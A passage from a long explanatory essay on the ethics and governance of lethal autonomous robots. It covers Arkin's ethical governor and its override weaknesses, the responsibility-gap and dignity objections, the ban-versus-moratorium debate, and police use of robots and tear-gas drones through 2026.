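The adaptor responds after an attack has gone wrong. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* explains that the adaptor uses a mathematical model of human guilt that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. Arkin chose guilt because psychologists had found that it can lead people to change their behaviour constructively. The robot's guilt is a number that the software uses to restrict its weapons, not something the robot feels.

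The adaptor compares the damage an attack caused with the damage the robot predicted, and raises the guilt value if the actual damage is unexpectedly high. As the value increases, the adaptor places tighter restrictions on which weapons the robot may use. For example, if the governor estimated that a bomb would kill no civilians but a patrol finds three dead, the robot might lose the use of its bombs but keep its chain gun.

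*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype that Arkin's group demonstrated in simulation. Arkin and Ulam thought the method could extend to compassion and empathy, and to robots that care for elderly people.

The adaptor depends on somebody finding out what the attack did. That is hard after an air strike on a building, and harder if the robot has misidentified its victims. A drone that mistakes three farmers for fighters and kills them will record three dead fighters. This matches its prediction, so its guilt value will not change. The adaptor also does nothing to prevent the first bad attack, and removing a bomb afterward does not correct the error that caused the attack. But the adaptor does make the robot more cautious, which is a safe reaction when nobody yet knows what went wrong.

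Arkin and colleagues wanted to keep machine learning away from the rules. The adaptor might revise the constraints based on experience, but only between missions, and the operator would receive an explanation of the changes before sending the robot out again. They did not advocate neural networks or similar methods for any of the ethical components, because nobody could inspect what such a system had learned.

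### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor is a program that an operator has to go through before a mission. It takes as input the operator's identity and training record, the chosen mission and the constraints that apply. The operator must accept the constraints one at a time. The program then outputs an authorised mission with the operator's name attached and passes the constraints to the governor.

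It has five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, military ID number and date of latest training, and the program checks these with a server.
2. The operator picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The program shows each obligation to use force in plain language, with related cases from the news. The operator has to acknowledge each one.
4. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training.
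5. The operator types their name to accept responsibility.

Arkin and colleagues also wanted responsibility to be accepted by whoever writes the rules of engagement and whoever translates them into a form the machine can use. The translator has unusual influence. If an officer writes "do not attack near hospitals" and a programmer sets "near" at 50 metres, the programmer has made a decision that could kill patients. People already disagreed about whether formally accepting responsibility would make it fair to blame them for a machine's mistake.

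To test the advisor, an experimenter played a new user and prepared two missions. One was the attack on the funeral. The program told the user about the obligation to fire on enemy fighters and the ban on firing near cultural property. The other was based on the Apache helicopter video that had troubled Arkin, in which the crew receives an order to kill a wounded man. The program explained the user's duties towards prisoners under the laws of war.

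The group reported success, but the test showed only that the right text appeared on the screen, and people can tick boxes without reading. The group was planning experiments to see whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely than people who did not.

### Overriding the governor

An operator can reverse the governor's decision in either direction:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides it? | Result |
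|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

One person can stop an attack immediately from the console, without giving a reason. Allowing an attack that the governor has blocked is deliberately more difficult. The program lists and explains each constraint that the attack would violate, and the operator has to check them off. Two authorised people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must send separate coded messages in the right order. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

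Arkin and colleagues justified having such an override by citing Walzer, who argued that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of "imminent catastrophe", and must then carry the guilt. They held that the robot should never make that decision. People who override the governor take all the responsibility for what the robot does, because it then stops being autonomous and becomes an extension of the soldier.

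The software combines the table's two settings with an "exclusive or" function, so an override reverses whatever the governor has decided. This is dangerous if the governor's decision changes while the override is on. Suppose the governor has approved an attack and the operator overrides it to stop the robot. If a civilian then walks into view, the governor changes its decision to "do not fire", the override reverses that decision too, and the robot can fire. The two-person procedure might catch this, depending on how engineers build it. A stop button that always prevents firing would avoid the problem.

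Arkin and colleagues also suggested that it might be wise to leave out the override for blocked attacks. Without it, they wrote, "the system can only err on the side of not firing". This is true only of errors that come from overriding the governor, because the governor itself can also approve an attack on the wrong person.

### What the governor has to take for granted

In both published scenarios, the simulation supplied the information that is hardest to obtain. It identified the people at the funeral as enemy fighters and the vehicles as an enemy convoy, and its map marked the cemetery, the hospital and the apartment building. The group also set the values for the military necessity of the targets and the effects of the weapons. The governor applied its rules correctly to these inputs, which shows that software can check rules of this kind. The scenarios didn't measure how often a robot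 with real cameras would kill the wrong person.

Suppose the farmer with a shotgun is walking through a border strip at night. If the sentry robot is 80% certain that he is a combatant and the minimum is 95%, the governor blocks the shot. If the sensors wrongly report 97%, the robot may fire. No prohibition protects him, because the blackboard lists him as an enemy soldier. Adding more laws to the governor's memory would not help, because the mistake happens before the governor checks them.

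Even if a robot's certainty percentages were accurate, people would still have to decide how certain it must be before it fires. If a robot fired at 1,000 targets and was exactly 95% certain about each, it would be wrong about 50 of them on average. Choosing the minimum certainty therefore means choosing how many mistakes to accept, and the laws of war do not set a figure.

Arkin's design assumed that a robot could identify targets accurately enough, which he and his colleagues acknowledged was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected better sensors and more data to eventually make robots better at this than people. They also pointed out that when an identification was uncertain, the robot could hold fire and move closer or look from another angle. This precaution works if the robot detects its own uncertainty, but it offers little protection if the robot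 assigns high confidence to a wrong identification. More sensors also help less with judging intent, such as whether a man carrying a rifle means to use it or hand it in.

Proportionality is harder to code than the ban on attacking hospitals. Programmers can mark hospitals on a map, but they have no common unit for comparing civilian harm with military gain to decide whether the harm is "excessive". The value of destroying a convoy can also change within an hour, because it depends on what the convoy carries and what the commander plans to do next. In the prototype, people assign the target a number from 1 to 5 in advance, and the robot looks up the corresponding limit on civilian harm. People have therefore made much of the judgement already, possibly before anyone knew that a taxi would be near the target.

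The lookup table has other gaps. Levels 3 and 4 allow the same harm, and level 5 allows even the highest category, "high collateral damage", so no category of civilian harm is too great for the most important targets. The law makes no such exception for them. Arkin's group described the values as purely hypothetical. A better table could fix these gaps, but somebody would still have to decide how many civilian deaths to accept at each level. The advisor would at least show the operator beforehand how the robot was going to judge proportionality, which most soldiers cannot do for their own judgement.

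The protection against misuse also has a gap. A commander who wants the robot to fire more freely could lower the minimum certainty, enlarge the kill zone or give every target a military necessity of 5, all of which would be simpler than using the override. These are mission settings, and the two-person lock on the laws of war in long-term memory does not cover them. The robot would then report that it had obeyed every constraint. Arkin and colleagues would have had the operator inspect and accept every mission obligation, so the operator's name would be on record, but an operator might find it hard to refuse a mission that a commander had approved.

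### What became of the design

In his final report to the army in September 2009, Arkin wrote that the project had completed all its goals, including designing, developing and implementing the ethical architecture. The goals were for a research prototype. Arkin and his colleagues had described the work as a proof of concept whose constraints were not meant to cover everything a real battlefield would require.

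Arkin told Robohub that he had designed the governor's architecture to be general, and that his group had since developed an "intervening" governor for health care. It monitors how patients and their carers treat each other, and the robot steps in if, for example, one of them becomes abusive. A mistaken intervention might embarrass someone but is unlikely to kill them, so the weaknesses in perception matter much less than they do in a weapon.

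Brutzman, Davis and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in California worked on unmanned ships and submarines instead. They complained that earlier approaches to robot ethics were either highly abstract or "hard wired" into one robot in a way that other people could not repeat. They wanted ethical constraints that people could define once and use on many kinds of robot.

The group organised a robot's software like the crew of a ship. The lowest level carries out single commands, such as turning the rudder 30 degrees to the left. The middle level handles tasks such as searching an area, and the top level corresponds to the ship's commander. A naval officer could read a mission written this way and see where a rule about using force applies. This partly addresses the worry about translation, because the officer who writes the rule would depend less on a programmer to interpret it, but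 it does not help a ship tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat.

In *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (2019), Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner studied what a robot should do when ethical theories recommend different actions. The National Science Foundation, the US government's agency for civilian research, funded the work. This problem did not arise for the 2007 governor because Arkin had taken all its prohibitions from the laws of war and the orders for the mission. A robot in someone's home has no equivalent rulebook, so its designers have to decide whose idea of right and wrong it should follow.

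## 2007 to 2019: objections to delegating lethal force, and the choice between a ban and a moratorium

From 2007 onwards, philosophers, roboticists and campaigners objected to delegating lethal force to robots. Some doubted that a robot could obey the laws of war. Others would have objected even if it always did, so Arkin's ethical governor would have satisfied only some of his critics, even with perfect sensors.

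### Nobody to hold responsible

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, published his objection in the same year as Arkin's design. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a pilotless aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. He stipulates that nothing has malfunctioned and that the machine had full knowledge of the situation. It also had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try instead. His argument goes like this:

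1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can fairly answer for the people it kills.
2. The programmers cannot fairly answer for a truly autonomous weapon, because it learns from experience and makes choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander who sends it out cannot either, because the orders influence what it does but do not determine it.
4. The machine cannot, because punishment has to make the offender suffer, and no foreseeable machine can suffer in the relevant sense.
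5. So nobody can, and armies may not use such weapons.

This is the "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for a similar problem with learning machines in general. Sparrow based his first premise on respect. An army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them "like vermin", he wrote, and their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepted that wars involve accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that make this normal, among which he counted anti-personnel mines.

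Sparrow compared the robot to a child soldier, whom a commander cannot fully control and who is too young to bear the blame. His objection does not depend on reliability, because a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height. Building a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, as Arkin aimed to do, would therefore not resolve Sparrow's objection.

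Who is to blame for a robot's mistakes depends largely on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow had in mind a machine that forms and revises its own goals. He thought existing weapons that steer themselves to a target raised no new problem, since the commander accepts the risk of a miss, as an artillery officer does. Arkin's robot was closer to these weapons, because people wrote its constraints and it was not supposed to revise them during a mission. But a robot can be unpredictable without having goals. Software that has learned to recognise tanks from photographs may mistake a tractor for one, and its makers may be unable to predict which tractor. A commander who uses the software knowing how often this happens accepts the risk, as the artillery officer does. If the testers gave the commander a false error rate, they share the blame.

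In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replied to Sparrow that the military chain of command can solve the problem of assigning responsibility. An officer who sends an untested robot into a village has made a wrong decision that was fully under the officer's control, whatever the robot does next. This argument works well for careless deployment, which is probably the most common case, but less well for Sparrow's example, in which nobody was careless.

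A senior officer could also agree beforehand to take the blame, much as Arkin's responsibility advisor had the operator type a name. Sparrow objected that it is unjust to punish officers for what they could not control. Consent makes this less unfair to the officer, but the families of the dead soldiers would learn who had accepted the blame without getting an explanation of the deaths.

The obvious way to avoid the gap is to have a person approve every attack, and the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems programme insisted to Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow doubted that it would last. He argued that battles were getting too fast for people, that enemies would attack the radio links, and that once one country dropped the requirement, the others would have a strong incentive to follow. He also pointed out that a fighter pilot may fire because a computer has displayed an aircraft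 as hostile, so the question of who answers for the computer's judgement remains even when a person pulls the trigger.

### Telling civilians from fighters

Noel Sharkey's main objection was that no robot could sense enough to distinguish combatants from other people. A robot's cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might show that something was a human, or at least an animal, but not much else. Face recognition existed in laboratories but worked badly on people who were moving, and British teenagers were evading surveillance cameras by wearing hoods. Sharkey conceded that robots might be no more of a problem than conventional bombardment if all enemies wore clear uniforms or, better still, radio tags, but insurgents wear neither.

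He wrote that a soldier fighting insurgents has to understand what other people intend. His examples were children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. The second example resembles the funeral in Arkin's simulation, where the governor blocked the attack because its map marked a cemetery. That rule would not have applied to a grave in an unmarked field.

Surrender is hard to recognise for the same reason. *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots*, by Marchant, Allenby and colleagues, describes how several Iraqis raised makeshift white flags to an American drone during the 1991 Gulf War. The drone was unarmed, but it was checking the damage from a battleship's guns, and the Iraqis wanted to avoid another shelling. People watching the drone's pictures could work out what the flags meant, but a robot acting alone would have to recognise a flag made from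 whatever cloth was available.

Arkin still answered that robots need only do better than soldiers, and he expected sensors to improve. Major Daniel Davis, an American veteran whom Sharkey quoted, wrote in 2007 that it was "delusional" to expect algorithms to make life-and-death decisions within about twelve years. Image recognition has improved enormously since then, so Sharkey's claims about cameras and faces are now out of date. His point about intentions has held up better, because a picture of a boy with a rifle does not show whether somebody made him carry it. But that point is also about what machines can do, and further progress could make it wrong.

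Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem, which Arkin tried to solve with his governor, is to choose the weapon and aiming point that will do the least harm to civilians. The hard problem, which Arkin's group had largely left to people, is to decide whether the military gain justifies any civilian deaths.

### Whether killing needs a person's judgement

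Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology at the New School in New York, went further in a 2012 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He argued that the laws of war implicitly require human judgement, so nobody can legitimately delegate the decision to kill, even to a machine that would decide correctly. He drew a comparison with a court, where a defendant would be entitled to have people hear the case, interpret the law and answer for the result even if a computer could predict verdicts perfectly. In Asaro's view, a soldier who applies proportionality is also interpreting the law.

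The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions offers some support for this. It addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who the drafters assumed would be people.

But the protocol does not say how long before the shot they must decide. An artillery officer who orders a barrage does not judge each person the shells will hit, and most lawyers would not call every barrage illegal for that reason. Arkin could say that a commander who approves a mission, with its targets and limits, has exercised the necessary judgement. This is plausible for an attack on a particular convoy within the next ten minutes, but much less so for an order to attack any convoy in a province this month, because the commander cannot know who will be on the roads. Asaro's argument therefore seems to show that people must judge each attack, but not necessarily that they must approve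 each shot.

In an interview, Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), Asaro carefully defined the weapons he opposed as systems that select and engage targets "without human supervision". A gun with an attentive supervisor would fall outside that definition, though it may fire before the supervisor has judged anything.

### The dignity of the person killed

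Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, raised an objection based on dignity in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. The argument is that a machine processing data about a person cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that dying by its decision is degrading. The objection applies to killing enemy soldiers as well as civilians, even when the killing is lawful and the robot has identified the right person.

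Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, gave the idea a philosophical basis. He conceded that the case for letting machines choose targets, at least in some restricted settings, was stronger than its critics had usually admitted. But he argued that even in war a soldier must relate to the enemy as a fellow human being, which a robot cannot do. He acknowledged that this argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a tool people use to kill, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention, which can differ between societies as burial customs do.

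Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves replied in the same journal, in a paper also called *Robots and Respect* (2016), that there is no real distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones. Firing a cruise missile, or a shell from 20 miles away, shows no more respect for the person it hits than using an autonomous weapon does. Soldiers who kill at close range may do it out of hatred, and it is hard to see why that death is more dignified.

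Both of Sparrow's objections are strongest if the robot counts as an agent that makes its own decisions. Veruggio and Arkin thought of it as a machine for which people remain responsible. On their view the objections are much weaker, but they keep some force because conventions matter in war. Many people would find it worse to learn that a machine, rather than a soldier, had chosen to kill a relative, and a treaty could reasonably reflect that. But if robots do kill fewer civilians than soldiers, someone who puts dignity first would have to argue that the civilians soldiers continued to kill by mistake were treated better than they would have been if robots had been used.

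*Targeting people* (2019), by the British disarmament group Article 36, proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons from targeting people while continuing to regulate those that target objects. This would answer the dignity objection in most cases, but autonomous weapons that target tanks would still kill the crews inside.

### Force that is easier to use

The last objection is that autonomous weapons could make armies fight more often. Governments may be more willing to start wars, and commanders to order attacks, when their own soldiers are not at risk. Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, warned in her foreword to UNODA's 2017 collection that autonomous weapons might lower the barriers to using force.

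Replacing soldiers with robots could increase the number of unlawful acts even if robots commit them at half the rate, because an army may use robots more often if they are cheap and put no soldiers at risk. Suppose that soldiers act unlawfully in 2% of their engagements and robots in 1%. Soldiers would commit 2 unlawful acts in 100 engagements. If the army sent robots out three times as often, they would commit 3 in 300 engagements.

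With these rates, the total number of unlawful acts stays the same if the army uses robots exactly twice as often as it used soldiers. In general, if robots fight *k* times as often as soldiers did, they reduce the total only if their rate of unlawful acts is below 1/*k* of the soldiers' rate.

This does not contradict Arkin's claim, which was only that robots could behave better than soldiers in the same circumstances. But better behavior would save civilian lives only if robots were not used much more often. Even robots that never acted unlawfully would not guarantee fewer civilian deaths, because the laws of war permit some, and tripling the number of lawful attacks could triple those deaths.

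The figures are invented, and nobody had real ones. Extra engagements aren't always bad, since some might stop a massacre that no government would have risked soldiers to prevent. One could also object that the argument applies to anything that protects soldiers, including remote-controlled drones.

Delegation does allow more attacks, though, because a remote-controlled robot needs an operator and the number of operators limits the number of attacks. Sharkey noted that military planners wanted one soldier to be able to launch a large-scale robot attack from the ground and air, which is impossible if that soldier has to operate each machine. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, came to see large-scale attacks as the main danger. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, he called the early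 focus on accidental attacks on civilians a strategic mistake. He was more worried that a small group could buy very large numbers of small, cheap weapons and release them together, an attack that better target recognition would make worse.

### What better machines would change

Good enough machines would clearly remove only Sharkey's objection about distinction and any part of the proportionality objection that concerns predicting harm. Engineers could in principle settle both by testing, though it would be difficult to test how well a robot understands intentions.

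The other objections would still apply to more accurate machines. Asaro and Heyns objected to a machine making the decision at all, so greater accuracy would not answer them, though giving it up would be a drawback of their position. The responsibility gap would probably widen as machines acted more independently. Sparrow allowed that a machine able to suffer and deserve punishment might close the gap, but losing it in battle would then matter as much as losing a soldier, which defeats the purpose of sending it. The objection about how often force is used may also get stronger, because armies will use a reliable weapon more readily than an unreliable one.

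Someone who objects only to poor target recognition has a reason to forbid the weapons until they improve, while someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill has a reason to forbid them permanently. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon. In an article promoted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), he asked which decisions people should make in war even if machines could make them. He thought a rule based on the answer would last longer than one based on current technology.

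### From a small committee to a campaign

In September 2009, Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the German physicist Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a small group of academics without any official standing. A year later, a workshop of experts in Berlin issued a statement calling for an international discussion of the "pressing dangers" that remote-controlled and autonomous armed robots posed to peace and to civilians. Marchant and colleagues note that a majority of the participants, but not all, supported it.

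Their own 2011 article had eleven authors, including Arkin and Patrick Lin, as well as a US Navy arms-control lawyer and a retired brigadier general. They wanted governments to discuss the rules before anyone deployed lethal autonomous robots, and they reviewed four broad ways to make those rules. The right-hand column applies each to a border sentry robot.

| Way of governing | Who would have to act | What it could mean for the sentry |
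|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles written into national policy | One government | The defence ministry requires a soldier to approve each shot |
| Changes to the laws of war or rules of engagement | States together for the laws, a military command for the rules | The sentry may fire by itself only during an attack |
| Treaties and other international agreements | The states that join | No member may build the automatic mode |
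| "Soft law", such as codes of conduct | Governments, companies or professional bodies that volunteer | The manufacturer promises not to sell the automatic mode |

This list was much closer to how armies work than the ten forms in the *Roboethics Roadmap* were, since rules of engagement can change overnight and soldiers have to obey them. Treaties are slower and leave gaps. Marchant and colleagues pointed out that the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries had not joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

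The eleven did not choose among the four. Gary Marchant, the lead author and a law professor at Arizona State University, told ASU News that they were not calling for a ban (*Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*). That was probably the most that a group including both Arkin and a Navy lawyer could agree on.

Human Rights Watch called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons in November 2012. It also asked governments to start legal reviews at once, covering both these weapons and technology that was not yet armed but could lead to them. In February 2013 it emailed Stuart Russell to ask him to support a campaign against killer robots. Russell recalls the organisation warning that robots might target children playing with toy guns and would lack the compassion that can restrain a soldier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental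 organisations, started that year. According to *Potential and Peril*, in Communications of the ACM, the campaign agreed that nobody was yet using fully autonomous weapons, but wanted a ban before existing systems became fully autonomous.

The campaigners questioned the machines' accuracy, as in their point about toy guns, and held as their central principle that machines must not have the power to decide who lives and dies. Making both objections helped to attract supporters, but only the second justifies a permanent ban.

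### Arkin's moratorium

In his 2013 report, Heyns had asked for a moratorium rather than a ban. He wanted each country to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on rules for them. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the UN's disarmament chief at the time recalls meeting Heyns and bringing the report to member states' attention.

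Arkin also supported a moratorium, but called a ban premature in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. A 2014 argument map from Georgia Tech's Ivan Allen College is titled *Ron Arkin's 2013 argument for a moratorium on deployment, but no ban*. Arkin later told Communications of the ACM that weapons which "can't do as well as human fighters" should not be in service. He wanted to judge each weapon separately, and to hold off until people understood the technology better.

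A ban and Arkin's moratorium would both have immediately stopped armies from deploying the weapons. But the moratorium, unlike a ban, would have let researchers keep improving the machines, and armies could have used them after showing that they met the standard. Under a permanent ban, supporters of the weapons would first have had to persuade governments to change the treaty. Arkin worried that a ban would throw away a chance to save civilians. Campaigners could answer that continued research would leave armies with finished weapons and a strong wish to use them.

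His standard was also incomplete. He did not name a body to test the robots, and a robot could pass the test and still raise the total number of unlawful acts if armies used it often enough. A moratorium that also limited how often armies used the weapons would be better but very hard to negotiate.

Support for a ban grew among scientists in July 2015, when AI and robotics researchers released an open letter that Stephen Hawking also endorsed. The letter called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", according to *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The word "offensive" left room for defensive guns like the Phalanx. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Communications of the ACM that he hoped to repeat the success of the ban on blinding lasers.

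The comparison with blinding lasers is only partly reassuring. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist who favoured a ban, wrote in Communications of the ACM that lethal autonomy is a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon. An inspector can identify a blinding laser, and doctors can recognise the injuries it causes, but a missile looks the same and leaves the same crater whether a person or a program picked the target. Violations would therefore be hard to detect under either a ban or a moratorium.

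Others favored regulation over either a ban or a moratorium. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, in the Yale Law Journal, modeled its proposal on an international protocol that restricts landmines without abolishing them, for example by requiring armies to fence off some minefields and to use mines that disarm themselves. Similar rules could require a sentry robot to stay within a marked area and switch off after a set time. Human Rights Watch (2016) tried to rebut 16 arguments against a ban and still wanted a binding prohibition.

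### The joint proposal of 2019

In October 2019, people from both sides published a joint plan, *A Path Towards Reasonable Autonomous Weapons Regulation*. They were Arkin, Russell, Scharre, Walsh and the computer scientists Leslie Kaelbling, Dorsa Sadigh and Bart Selman. Their main proposal was that states consider a renewable five-year moratorium on developing, deploying, transferring and using lethal autonomous weapons against people. It would cover weapons that, once activated, select and attack people on foot without further human action.

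The authors suggested that states might exempt several kinds of weapon from this:

- fixed defences of occupied bases, with a human supervisor
- systems that automatically return fire, within limits, to protect people nearby
- devices that deter pursuers for a limited time
- larger weapons that target hand-held arms such as rifles, if civilians have adequate protection

The moratorium would not apply to weapons used against vehicles and equipment, non-lethal weapons, or research on reducing harm to civilians. It would also allow a robot to hunt, within a limited time and area, a particular person whom a human had already decided to attack.

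The first exemption might well cover a supervised border sentry like South Korea's, depending on whether a guard post counts as a base. The fourth is close to Canning's rule about targeting weapons and has the same weakness, since a farmer's shotgun is also a hand-held weapon. The farmer's safety would depend mostly on the condition about protecting civilians.

The other recommendations dealt with risks that a moratorium would not remove. One was for common principles on human involvement, under which the people who launch an attack must understand the weapon and the situation well enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and must limit it in time, space and type of target. These principles go some way towards Asaro's position, though they do not require anyone to approve each shot. The rest were for measures to prevent robots from escalating a conflict by accident, measures to keep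 the weapons from criminals and terrorists, and research on making weapons comply with the law, including whether autonomy makes countries more willing to fight.

Russell and Walsh conceded the most in the text. Both had backed a permanent ban, but they accepted a temporary measure with exemptions, intended partly to find out whether the weapons could comply with the law at least as well as people. They also put their names to Arkin's central claim, that AI could improve compliance with the laws of war and reduce harm to civilians.

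Arkin had mainly wanted to delay deployment, but now also accepted a pause on development, except for research to reduce harm. He also agreed that matching human performance might not be the only condition for ending the pause. Scharre had stressed how quickly technology makes rules outdated, and the renewable five-year term allowed for that. None of them had to abandon their underlying view, because the plan left open whether a machine that met every legal test should be allowed to decide to kill. States would have had to face that question each time the moratorium came up for renewal.

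The exemption for non-lethal weapons also left out half of what Arkin had asked about in 2006. The moratorium would not have covered a robot that decided by itself to fire tear gas or rubber bullets into a crowd.

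## 2007 to 2026: robots that use force in policing and crowd control

Companies were offering police robots with less-lethal weapons long before the 2019 plan exempted such weapons. iRobot (2007), the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, announced in June of that year that it would work with Taser International on robots that could "remotely engage, incapacitate and control dangerous suspects". Their working model was a PackBot, a small tracked robot, with a Taser stun gun attached. The Sun Journal reported that Foster-Miller, which made the army's SWORDS robot, already offered a version of its Talon robot that could carry a Taser.

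An operator would decide when to fire. A wire story on sen.news mentions a fear that autonomous robots might one day use lethal force. Jim Rymarcsuk, an iRobot vice president, replied that a human was in the loop and that the company was not giving the robot "the capability to use force on its own". Army Technology also reported this reply. He added that iRobot had no plans "right now" to sell a robot with a lethal weapon.

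These statements covered only one company's plans, so they did not restrict what police could do with other robots. Rymarcsuk's distinction between lethal weapons and Tasers was also open to dispute. Critics said that Tasers could kill people, particularly those who use drugs or have heart problems. Taser International answered that no weapon is risk-free and that Tasers save lives when officers use them in place of something more dangerous.

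### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an army reservist, shot and killed five police officers during a rally in Dallas. He then took cover at the end of a hallway in a community college and held off the police for more than four hours while they tried to negotiate. The police put a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, on a bomb-disposal robot, sent it down the hallway and detonated the charge near him, killing him. It was the first time an American police force had killed anyone with a robot. DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016) describes the robot as remote-controlled.

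The police chief, David Brown, said he made the decision himself, because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the threat, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018). The robot delivered the force but made no decisions. The Dallas Observer quoted Brown as later saying that the method had "never been tried, never been thought of". If so, the police almost certainly had no rule about it, and Brown had to decide during an emergency whether killing by robot was acceptable at all.

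The investigation produced no rule either. In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers, which settled only whether they would face trial. KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the public could not see the negotiation transcripts or the ballistic reports. Without them, outsiders cannot easily judge whether Johnson was still an imminent threat when the bomb went off, or whether the police could have kept waiting.

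### Oakland and San Francisco, 2022

A 2021 California law requires police to list their military-grade equipment and get local approval for its use. David Chiu, who wrote the law as a state legislator, told Fortune (2022) that he had not thought about "so-called killer robots" at the time. But the law led two cities to discuss such robots publicly before an emergency, which Dallas had not done.

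Police in Oakland wanted permission to load a bomb-disposal robot with shotgun rounds. Bomb squads fit these robots with a device that disables explosives but can also fire live ammunition. Government Technology's *Oakland, Calif., Is Weighing Lethal Capability for Police Robot* reports that a civilian oversight board objected. The idea was dropped soon afterward, and IoT World Today's *San Francisco Reverses Killer Robot Ruling* attributes this to an intense backlash.

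On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with remote-controlled robots in emergencies. Wessling (2022), in *San Francisco will allow police to use robots with deadly force*, reports that someone's life had to be in imminent danger and that only a few high-ranking officers could authorise the attack. Officers also had to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, but this condition was weaker than it looked, because they could skip the alternatives if they concluded that these would not work. The police had 12 working robots and said that they might attach explosives to one, but did not plan to attach guns.

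A week later the board had to vote again, which is normally a technicality, according to Mission Local. By then the plan had attracted worldwide news coverage and a protest letter from 44 community organisations. The supervisors reversed themselves and banned the police from using robots for deadly force for the time being, while a committee reconsidered the policy. One supervisor wrote that he did not consider it progress to make state violence "more remote, distanced, & less human", according to the California Globe. Police chief Bill Scott replied that the department could not accept limits on how it responded to the worst case.

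Ryan Jenkins, the philosopher who had answered Sparrow's argument about respect, found San Francisco's original plan more worrying than the Dallas killing. In Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022), he said that Dallas had been a single event, but a general policy would permit such force regularly. A written policy also has advantages over improvisation, however. It names the officers who may decide, and it gives the public a chance to object, which nobody in Dallas had and San Francisco's residents used within a week.

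### Tear gas from drones

Police and soldiers have used flying robots against crowds more readily than ground robots. Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinian protesters near the Gaza border fence in 2018. Police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to farmers marching towards Delhi in February 2024. Some of the farmers flew kites to bring the drones down.

The latest case was in Tirana, Albania's capital, on 28 November 2026, during protests demanding the prime minister's resignation. Sula (2026), in *À Tirana, des drones largueurs de gaz lacrymogène pour réprimer la contestation*, reports that Albanian police used water cannon and ordinary gas grenades, and dropped tear gas from drones for the first time. Some protesters threw stones, fireworks and petrol bombs. UNN's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026) reports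 that 61 people were injured in the clashes, but does not specify how many were hurt by the drones. It adds that officials had not yet confirmed the use of drones.

Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* includes a photograph of a crashed drone and equipment with the name of Specrys, an Israeli company that makes systems for spreading tear gas from the air. The newspaper reported that police had given no warning before using the drones, and asked what protocol allowed police to drop gas on a crowd that included peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by.

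Nobody has reported that the drones chose where to drop the gas, so this was probably remote-controlled force. But in the days afterwards it was not clear who had ordered it. Albania's ombudsman, the People's Advocate, told the Tirana police to preserve their radio traffic and the video from drones, vehicles and body cameras. Balkanweb published an article titled *Kush urdhëroi përdorimin e forcës?* ("Who ordered the use of force?"). In March, after an earlier protest, the ombudsman's *Preliminary Report Of The People's Advocate On The Development Of The Protest* (2026) had already criticised the lack of protocols for using tear gas.

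Police can also use unarmed drones to make people leave an area. In August 2026 Turkish police sent drones with loudspeakers to disperse people drinking in public, according to Bianet's *'This is a police drone'* (2026). Loudspeaker announcements are not force, though they may work partly because people wonder what will happen if they stay.

### Why less-lethal force is not an easier case

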